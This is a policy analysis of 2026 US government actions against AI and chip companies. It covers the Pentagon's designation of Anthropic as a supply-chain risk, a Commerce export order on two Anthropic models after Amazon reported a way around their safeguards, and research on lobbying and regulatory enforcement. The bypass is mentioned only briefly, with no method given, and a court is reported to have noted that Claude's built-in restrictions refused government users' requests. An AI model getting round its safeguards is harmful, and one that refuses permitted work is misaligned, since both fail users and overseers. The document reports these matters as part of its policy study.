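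The trade talks therefore probably contributed most to the July decision, and Huang's access to Trump probably mattered more in December. The government did not have to show in either case that the risk behind the original halt had gone away. Export controls can stop a company quickly, but they are not a reliable way to keep it stopped. If an official ordered such a halt to deal with a dangerous technology, the president could lift the halt in exchange for concessions on another subject.

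### Beijing's limits and the turn against sales in 2026

Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau enforces export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July 2026, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

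By then China was the main obstacle. In August it began approving imports case by case, and Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, received the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that the chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

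Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. No new order required it to stop, but the sales had become much harder to defend. Huang had resigned five days before the announcement over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. He soon returned, and a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026) that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. During his absence, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

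Controls tightened despite the White House's support for Huang. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also restricts chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, with an exception for many American buyers (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, far more than the H20 halt did. BIS (2026), Kessler's bureau, said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which may mean that the White House had lost confidence in the bureau's handling of chip exports.

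Congress is considering a halt that would be harder to reverse. The AI OVERWATCH Act, another bill that Banks supports, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to review licences for other advanced chips. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, nevertheless agreed on 3 December to add the bill and two others on chip controls to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

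At a hearing that day, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and now claimed to support his new bill. That is roughly Nvidia's entire federal lobbying budget for 2025, which also covered other subjects, so Banks probably overstated the amount spent against the act.

The 30-day review may do little to limit chip sales. It follows the process for arms sales, in which Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution, as FDD Action (2026) explained. The president can veto such a resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The 18-month ban would be a stronger limit, because a president who wanted to offer China the chips in a trade deal would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

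## The federal orders against Anthropic in 2026

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February and March, President Trump and the Defense Department tried to cut the company off from government work because it would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon reported a way around their safeguards. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone.

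### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

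In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, exchanged draft contract terms with him by email for three months.

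On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, because they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

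The next afternoon, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Defense Department and some others would get six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude the same day, and the Treasury and others soon followed.

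Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that day. Having a replacement probably made the decision less politically risky, because a defence secretary with only one capable supplier would have had to explain to commanders why they were losing it.

### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Both allow him to exclude a supplier from certain sensitive purchases, but they define the risk differently, and challenges to a designation go to a different court under each.

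| | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Section 4713, passed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
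| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February covered contractors' unrelated business, which neither law allows. The department's justification, a four-page memo by Michael, is dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its appeal brief that it received notice on 4 March but did not get the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

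In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown because the company insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government later abandoned much of this argument. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic also showed, without being contradicted, that it could not access or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

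Michael's conduct makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur. On 4 March, two days after he had called the company an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The designation was more likely a way to win the contract dispute, a punishment for criticising the department in public, or both. Hegseth threatened it before Amodei's public refusal and would presumably have dropped the threat if Anthropic had signed, which suggests he wanted leverage. He may also have been punishing the company, since he and Trump attacked its ideology at length when they announced their decisions, and newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks.

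In either case, the department excluded Claude because Anthropic would not remove two restrictions it considered necessary for safety, not because the department had found the model dangerous. A government with the power to halt sales can therefore also use it to press a company to weaken its safeguards.

### Trade groups, senators and other objectors

Groups that often disagree about AI policy united against the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the court filings. In the main round of briefing at the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who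 wrote about export controls as a "kill switch", also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

TechNet (2026) filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic with three other technology trade associations. Chamber of Progress joined a separate brief for the company. Both groups had been on the opposite side from Anthropic over SB 53, and they probably acted in their own interest. The four associations told the San Francisco court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Any company that sells software to the Pentagon under its own terms of use had reason to worry.

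Senior members of both parties on the Senate's defence committees had urged the two sides to settle before the deadline. After Trump's announcement, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, questioned whether the administration had acted on careful analysis or for political reasons. Hegseth still signed the designation four days later.

The only brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the San Francisco court had underestimated the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is the government's best argument, because a commander cannot easily plan operations that depend on a tool whose maker might dispute how she uses it. But the department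 could have solved the problem by buying a different model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

### The conflicting court rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days later. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit judges, who were far more sympathetic to the government, refused to suspend the other designation during a war. They weighed the military's needs against what they called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

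In her main ruling on 27 August, Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a fair chance to respond before they acted. She also found that the company did not fit section 3252's definition, because Congress wrote that law to deal with hostile actors who might secretly sabotage military systems. She blocked most of the agencies involved from carrying out the orders but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

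A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached almost the opposite conclusion about the 2018 law. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority read "manipulate" to mean controlling how a product works, whatever the motive, so a law about sabotage can cover a supplier that openly enforces an agreed restriction. CCIA, a technology trade association, is not neutral, since it had signed the joint brief for Anthropic, but its concern about this definition follows directly from the court's reasoning.

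The two courts also described the facts differently. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the D.C. Circuit noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin found that the limits on the military version were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. This may be partly because agencies used different versions. The best-known refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial model.

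The majority, Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. In a memo to employees on 27 February, Amodei had attributed the company's treatment partly to its support for regulation and its lack of support for Trump. If he was right, the designation punished Anthropic for its politics, and other companies might hesitate to support AI rules. The evidence for his explanation is weaker than the evidence that officials resented Anthropic's public stand on military uses, which Hegseth and Michael both mentioned.

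Karen Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers only deliberate subversion through deception. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning.

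The full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case when Morse (2026) reviewed it on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*. Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had overturned similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic's position is much as MeriTalk described it in April, when the early rulings had split the same way. The company cannot sell to the Defense Department, and contractors cannot use Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies may use Claude and contractors may use it elsewhere.

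The designation has lasted nine months so far, much longer than the June order. If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, officials will find it easier to defend future exclusions in court, whether they are based on real evidence that a model is unsafe for military use or imposed on a company for being cautious.

### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

Anthropic had been repairing its relations with other parts of the government while it fought the Pentagon. In April it announced a project to let selected organisations use an early Mythos model to find and fix security flaws, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that the administration was defending the designation in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos.

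Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Mythos is for selected organisations, while Fable has more safeguards and is for general use. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Amazon soon found what it considered a way around the safeguards, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A US official told Axios that the government then ran its own tests.

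Amazon's part in the order is unusual because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. It stood to lose money if the models went offline, which makes its warning more credible. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and it may have worried about being blamed if one of its customers misused Claude. There is no public evidence that Jassy asked for a halt, and he might have expected officials to ask Anthropic for a fix instead.

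Officials at first tried to avoid an order, but Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls.

The is-informed letter treated access to either model by any foreign national as a restricted export. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the restriction applied to a French engineer in California as well as to a customer in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026).

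The rule applied to foreigners, so Anthropic could in theory have kept serving Americans. But it had no quick way to check every user's nationality, and some of the people who ran the models were themselves foreign, so it suspended access for everyone. When Amodei called back that night and said the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Anthropic replied that the reported weaknesses were minor and already known, and that Fable's safeguards were among the strongest in the industry (Free Press Journal's *US Orders Anthropic To Restrict Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Access*). A group of cybersecurity experts later told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. That is a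 good argument that the order was unfair to Anthropic, but a weaker one that it was unnecessary, because officials could have restricted the other models too if the problem was serious.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a fair process set out in statute. This went further than its position in 2024, when it objected to SB 1047 allowing injunctions before any harm had occurred. Under such a process, the government would presumably tell the company what evidence it had, what the company needed to fix and how to appeal. The June letter included little of this, and limits on court review of export decisions made it uncertain whether a lawsuit would help.

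### From the first repairs to full release

The talks lasted almost three weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. The Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office also took part. Axios reported that officials held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue.

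Executives and engineers did much of the negotiating. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke several times to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, during the first weekend. He later went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, became more involved as the talks grew more technical. Amodei and Brown probably do not count as lobbyists under federal rules, so Anthropic's quarterly report covers only part of the company's effort to get the order lifted.

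In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, Bove reported. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the letter.

Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to address the government's concerns. It said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The company hoped these arrangements would become "the basis for systematic rules for the whole industry". They could help officials find dangers earlier, but they give officials no new legal power to block a release.

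### Pressure on the government and on Anthropic

Officials had several reasons to lift the order quickly, apart from any repairs:

- **Customers** wanted the models back, though the damage was limited because the models had been available for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on them.
- **Cyber defenders** wanted Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The National Security Agency was reportedly using an earlier version by April, so a long halt could have deprived the government itself of a better tool.
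- **Allied governments** saw their citizens and companies treated like those of US adversaries. The order caused an international backlash, according to Axios, and allies called for cooperation on safety standards at the G7 summit that month, where Bessent and Lutnick appeared beside Trump.
- **Rival developers** feared the precedent. If one reported weakness could take Anthropic's models offline within days, OpenAI and Google could not be sure of keeping their own next models on the market.

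The partial release fits the second of these pressures best, since it restored Mythos to American companies and agencies while foreign customers waited. It also made sense for safety reasons, because officials could track 100 selected organisations more easily than millions of anonymous users. The rivals' concern probably influenced the rules for later releases more than it influenced when this order ended.

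Anthropic had strong reasons to give way as well. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had filed for an initial public offering and was trying to go public before OpenAI. Bove pointed out that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the offering, as could the risk that officials might switch off its models at will. The company also still relied on federal contracts outside the Pentagon.

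These pressures made Anthropic more willing to accept tests and conditions that it might otherwise have resisted. A company without a planned share sale could have held out longer, and officials would have had to choose between prolonging the halt and backing down. A planned share sale can therefore make a halt easier to enforce, but it also gives investors a reason to lobby against one.

### Repairs or lobbying as the cause of the reversal

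According to an unnamed US official, CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first set of changes to the models, and agency heads approved the models only after further work. This is the best evidence that the changes mattered, since if lobbying alone had ended the order, officials would probably have accepted the first offer or lifted the controls without any changes. The official had a reason to describe the review as careful, but the models' gradual return is consistent with the account.

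Other evidence suggests the repairs were only part of the reason. Anthropic's promise to hand over future models went well beyond fixing one weakness, so the settlement was partly a political bargain. The experts' letter also makes it unclear why officials wanted such thorough repairs from one company if its rivals' models had the same problem. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the final version was much safer than the one the agencies had rejected, or whether the agencies accepted a smaller improvement because they wanted to settle.

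Most likely, the agencies' demands determined what Anthropic had to change, while pressure from customers, allies and the company itself made everyone work faster. Nineteen days is very short for a review by so many agencies, but the speed may have been reasonable because Anthropic's engineers were in Washington and the problem was specific. The reversal still had a better technical basis than the end of the H20 chip halt, which officials tied to a trade deal.

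Conventional lobbying probably mattered less than direct access to senior officials. Anthropic needed people who could explain the models to specialists and others who could reach a cabinet secretary by phone, and it had both. A small developer in the same position might have fixed its model just as well but waited much longer for approval.

### OpenAI's delay and the FTC investigation

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also on hold when Anthropic's returned. A source told Axios that OpenAI had no view of Anthropic's talks with the White House but was holding daily technical discussions with the government about its own release. OpenAI later released the model to users in stages.

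Axios reported discussions with OpenAI, not a binding order like the one Anthropic received. Delaying a release is also much easier politically than withdrawing a model. The disadvantages of an informal delay are that officials do not have to say what danger worries them and that the company can end the delay if it is willing to anger them. The order against Anthropic probably made informal requests to other developers more effective, because OpenAI had just seen what might happen if it refused.

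The FTC has investigated Anthropic and OpenAI more slowly. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The inquiry began in the summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

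The FTC's inquiry does not itself stop either company from selling a model, but Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. If the agency found that a company had misled customers about its safeguards, it could seek an order lasting far longer than the June controls. The agency would have to prove its case, whereas Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos without publishing its evidence.

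The inquiry also weakens the idea that political allies can protect a company from regulators. OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to Trump's super PAC, yet the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI along with Anthropic. So far, however, this is a limited test of whether donations offer protection, because officials risk much less by sending subpoenas than by taking ChatGPT offline.

### Poor relations and the limits of lobbying

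Anthropic's poor relations with the White House probably made halting its models politically easier. In February Trump had called the company "radical left" and its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", so few of his supporters were likely to object when his administration acted against it again. The company's Biden-era hires and its gift to Public First had also hurt relations. Officials who trusted Amodei might have accepted a promise to repair Fable while it stayed online.

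The comparison with OpenAI supports this explanation only weakly. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so officials did not need a letter to keep it off the market. OpenAI also began its talks after Anthropic's experience had shown what the government was willing to do. A fair comparison would need a similar warning about an OpenAI model already in use.

Relations with Anthropic were also improving by June. Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, had earlier worked with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to resume contact with the company. Many of the agencies that reviewed the models wanted to use them. This may help explain why the June order lasted less than three weeks, while the Pentagon's designation, which came out of a much angrier dispute, remains in force.

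Anthropic's record lobbying in early 2026 did not prevent either order, partly because of timing. Lobbyists usually work on a bill or regulation for months, but Commerce sent its letter three days after Anthropic released the models. Some of the second quarter's record spending must also have come after the letter.

Anthropic also had few people to lobby. Many people have to agree before Congress passes a bill, and a company can try to persuade any of them to object. To act against Anthropic, Trump needed only his defence secretary in February and his commerce secretary in June. The company would have had to persuade Trump or the secretary involved, and in February the obvious way to do that was to give up the restrictions it was defending.

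Other companies can also use their access to officials to make a halt more likely. Despite Anthropic's spending on lobbyists, Amazon's chief executive brought Anthropic's safeguards to the government's attention just by contacting the Treasury secretary.

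## What studies of other industries show about influence and enforcement

Governments have so rarely ordered leading AI companies to stop that nobody can test statistically whether political spending prevents such orders. Regulators act against banks, nuclear plants and listed companies much more often, so researchers can compare companies that spend money on politics with similar ones that do not. Several studies suggest that influence weakens enforcement, though the evidence on officials who later take industry jobs partly contradicts this.

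### Political spending as a signal

In *Flexing Muscle* (2005), Gordon and Hafer proposed that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. In their model, a company knows how hard it would resist an unwelcome decision by a regulatory agency, for example by asking members of Congress to cut the agency's budget. The agency does not know this, but it can see what the company spends on politics. Because the agency would rather avoid a fight, it leaves the company alone more often if the spending suggests that the company would resist.

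The spending works as a signal because a company with little at stake has no reason to match it. Suppose strict inspections would cost one power company $50 million and another $2 million. The first would come out ahead by giving $5 million to political campaigns in return for lighter inspections, but the second would lose money. An agency that sees the $5 million can infer that the company has a lot at stake and will probably fight. The spending can therefore lead to lighter inspections without changing any election or law.

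The model makes two predictions. Large political donors will obey the rules less than small ones, yet the agency will monitor them less. Companies with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending, probably because the agency cannot ignore such problems, so the spending would be wasted. Gordon and Hafer tested both predictions on 63 privately operated nuclear power plants, comparing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection records with the parent companies' political spending. They found strong evidence for the first and qualified support for the second.

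The same commission once held back an order very similar to a halt order. In autumn 2001, inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report described in Sullivan's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Help With the Fine Print*. In February 2002, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel vessel (SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*). This account does not mention political donations, so it does not support the signalling model, but it does show that officials may hesitate over a company's losses even after drafting an order.

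A super PAC with a large reserve, such as Leading the Future, could be a signal of this kind, though gifts to the president's allies would be more likely to reach the officials who can halt a model fastest. The nuclear result probably applies best to routine decisions the public never sees, such as how thoroughly a government tester examines a new model. A halt order against a famous AI company would be front-page news, and the second prediction implies that the signal is least useful once a danger is public. Contrary to that prediction, Anthropic lobbied more as its disputes with the government became public, but it was probably trying to settle them, not to scare regulators away.

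### A simple rule for when an official acts

A simple decision rule shows how such pressure could change the outcome. Suppose an official orders a halt only if the probability of harm (*p*) times the size of the harm (*H*) is greater than the political cost of the halt (*C*):

*p × H > C*

The official therefore acts only if the probability is greater than *C* divided by *H*. The numbers below are invented.

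| Size of the harm | Political cost | Probability needed for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Above 20% |
| 10 | 5 | Above 50% |
| 100 | 2 | Above 2% |
| 100 | 5 | Above 5% |

If the harm is 10 and an advertising campaign raises the political damage an official would suffer by acting from 2 to 5, it changes her decision only if she thinks the probability of harm is between 20 and 50 per cent. Below that range she would not have acted even without the campaign, and above it she would still act. Early evidence about a new model could easily put her estimate in that range, because tests may show that the model would help an attacker but not whether anyone will attack.

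For a harm of 100, the same campaign matters only if the probability of harm is between 2 and 5 per cent. Political pressure should therefore make less difference when an official believes that a catastrophe is possible. A company might then do better to dispute the danger, since persuading her that the harm is 10 instead of 100 raises the probability needed to justify action tenfold. If the company's evidence is good, disputing the danger improves her decision.

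Groups that want stricter rules can have the opposite effect. If they convince the official that voters will blame her for a disaster she could have prevented, she might count a harm of 10 as 20. If acting would do her political damage of 5, she would then act when the probability of disaster was above 25 per cent, rather than 50 per cent.

The rule describes how an official might behave, not how she should. It leaves out the damage that a mistaken halt would do to hospitals and businesses, except where their anger adds to the political pressure against halting. Lobbyists sometimes inform her of that damage, so more pressure does not always make her decision worse.

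### Banks that lobby

The most direct evidence on lobbying and enforcement comes from American banks. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. If a bank that did not lobby had a 10 per cent chance of facing an action, a similar bank that lobbied would have about a 5.5 per cent chance.

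An earlier version of the study, Lambert (2015), covered commercial and savings banks from 1999 to 2012. It counted only severe, public actions against the banks themselves, such as formal agreements to correct a problem and cease-and-desist orders. Lambert controlled for measures of each bank's financial health because regulators act more often against weak banks.

Banks that lobby may still differ from other banks in ways these measures miss. Lambert therefore also used two factors that should affect how much a bank lobbies but not directly affect how regulators treat it: the distance from the bank's headquarters to Washington and the number of offices it had at the start. The second is less convincing, because a bank that started large might get different treatment for years afterwards.

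In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lambert also reported that each additional year of lobbying reduced the probability of an enforcement action by 11.4 per cent. In the 2015 version, lobbyists who had worked in public office were more effective than others, especially when regulators were taking many actions. If the same is true of AI, lobbying may protect Meta and Google, which have longer records in Washington, more than it protects Anthropic or OpenAI.

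Lambert used banks' performance to test whether lobbying reduced enforcement by giving regulators accurate information about healthy banks or through regulatory capture. Banks that lobbied had a 12 per cent higher risk of default and an almost 50 per cent lower return on assets. He concluded that capture fitted the evidence better, but that he could not rule out some role for information.

Weak banks might also lobby to give regulators accurate information. *Lobbying, Regulatory Enforcement and Corporate Governance* (Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel, 2019) found that bank holding companies were more likely to lobby if they were well governed but owned poorly performing subsidiaries. In the paper's model, lobbying lets a bank tell the regulator that it is better than its results suggest, so the regulator may be right to listen. This explanation makes Lambert's performance figures less decisive,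 but it does not easily explain why lobbying banks expanded more aggressively before the financial crisis and ended up with more bad loans.

Lambert's finding is an average across many banks, most of them little known outside their own regions. A regulator can give such a bank more time without anyone noticing. That is harder with a famous AI model once its danger is public, although officials can still quietly ask for a fix before issuing an order. Lobbying did not prevent the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but some companies that lobbied would still have received orders even if lobbying had halved the chance of one.

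Most bank enforcement actions require a bank to correct its practices but let it stay open. An AI company would probably fight harder against losing its main product, and its customers would join in, so regulators could face a stronger political backlash than any in the bank data. The danger from the product could also be much greater than the danger from a bank's practices.

### Donors and access to Congress

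Companies often say that political money buys access to politicians but not their decisions. This is hard to test by comparing donors with non-donors, because politicians may prefer to meet people who agree with them, and those people are also more likely to donate. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem by running an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

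In summer 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the offices belonged to members of one party who had not yet sponsored the bill. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and randomly chose one in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as "active political donors". The emails to the other two described them only as "concerned constituents". All the visitors were donors.

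| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told about donors (64) | Offices told about constituents (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including the two above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone from the office | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors got meetings with more senior people, but not more meetings. The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the true size of the advantage is uncertain because the 12.5 per cent represents only eight offices and the 2.4 per cent only three. The emails did not say that the visitors had given money to the member they wanted to meet, so giving to some politicians may improve a donor's access to others.

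The experiment provides little evidence about decisions. Only nine members became sponsors of the bill during the study, and the share who did so was the same in both groups.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent requests for public records to local governments in five states and found no evidence of an advantage for donors. Donors could still have an advantage in getting meetings, because a town clerk has a legal duty to answer a records request, while a chief of staff can choose whom to meet. A cabinet secretary can likewise choose whether to take a chief executive's call.

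Donations probably matter less for gaining access to officials when the donor is one of the most famous AI companies, whose executives can already reach cabinet secretaries, than when it is a small developer or a safety group with evidence that a model should stay offline.

Many researchers doubt that donations buy much. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder pointed out that companies would give far more if gifts reliably bought decisions worth billions. They concluded that most donations are a form of political participation, mainly by individuals, rather than an investment in policy. Kalla and Broockman report that more than 75 per cent of the earlier research surveyed in the 2003 paper was inconclusive or pointed the opposite way.

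The same puzzle applies to AI. The industry gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms, a large sum in politics but only about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's valuation that May. Donors may have expected little in return, or they may have thought a small sum was enough.

Studies of money that donors have already given can also miss the influence of money they might give. Kalla and Broockman compare this to police who conclude that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the threat from a super PAC's unspent money, but it is not evidence that the threat works.

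### Former officials and the value of their contacts

Lobbyists' income gives some idea of what their contacts are worth. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator suffered an immediate and lasting 24 per cent fall in revenue when that senator left office. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) reported that revenue also fell when senators left unexpectedly, which makes it less likely that clients left for other reasons.

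The lobbyists presumably knew no less about policy the day after the senator left, so their clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator. However, the study measures what clients paid, and clients may have overestimated what a lobbyist's contacts could do for them.

The finding should apply well to halt orders, because so few people can sign one. A lobbyist who knows the commerce secretary could be very valuable during a crisis, but much less valuable after the secretary resigns. Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration had lost many of their contacts in office by the time the company faced its first order.

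Officials might also go easy on companies that could later employ them. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested this on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules for American financial markets. The study traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of them later joined private law firms.

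A law firm might hire an SEC lawyer for her contacts or for her skill. She would have a reason to be lenient and make friends if firms wanted contacts, and a reason to win difficult cases if they wanted skill. deHaan and colleagues measured how tough SEC lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether it referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive personally.

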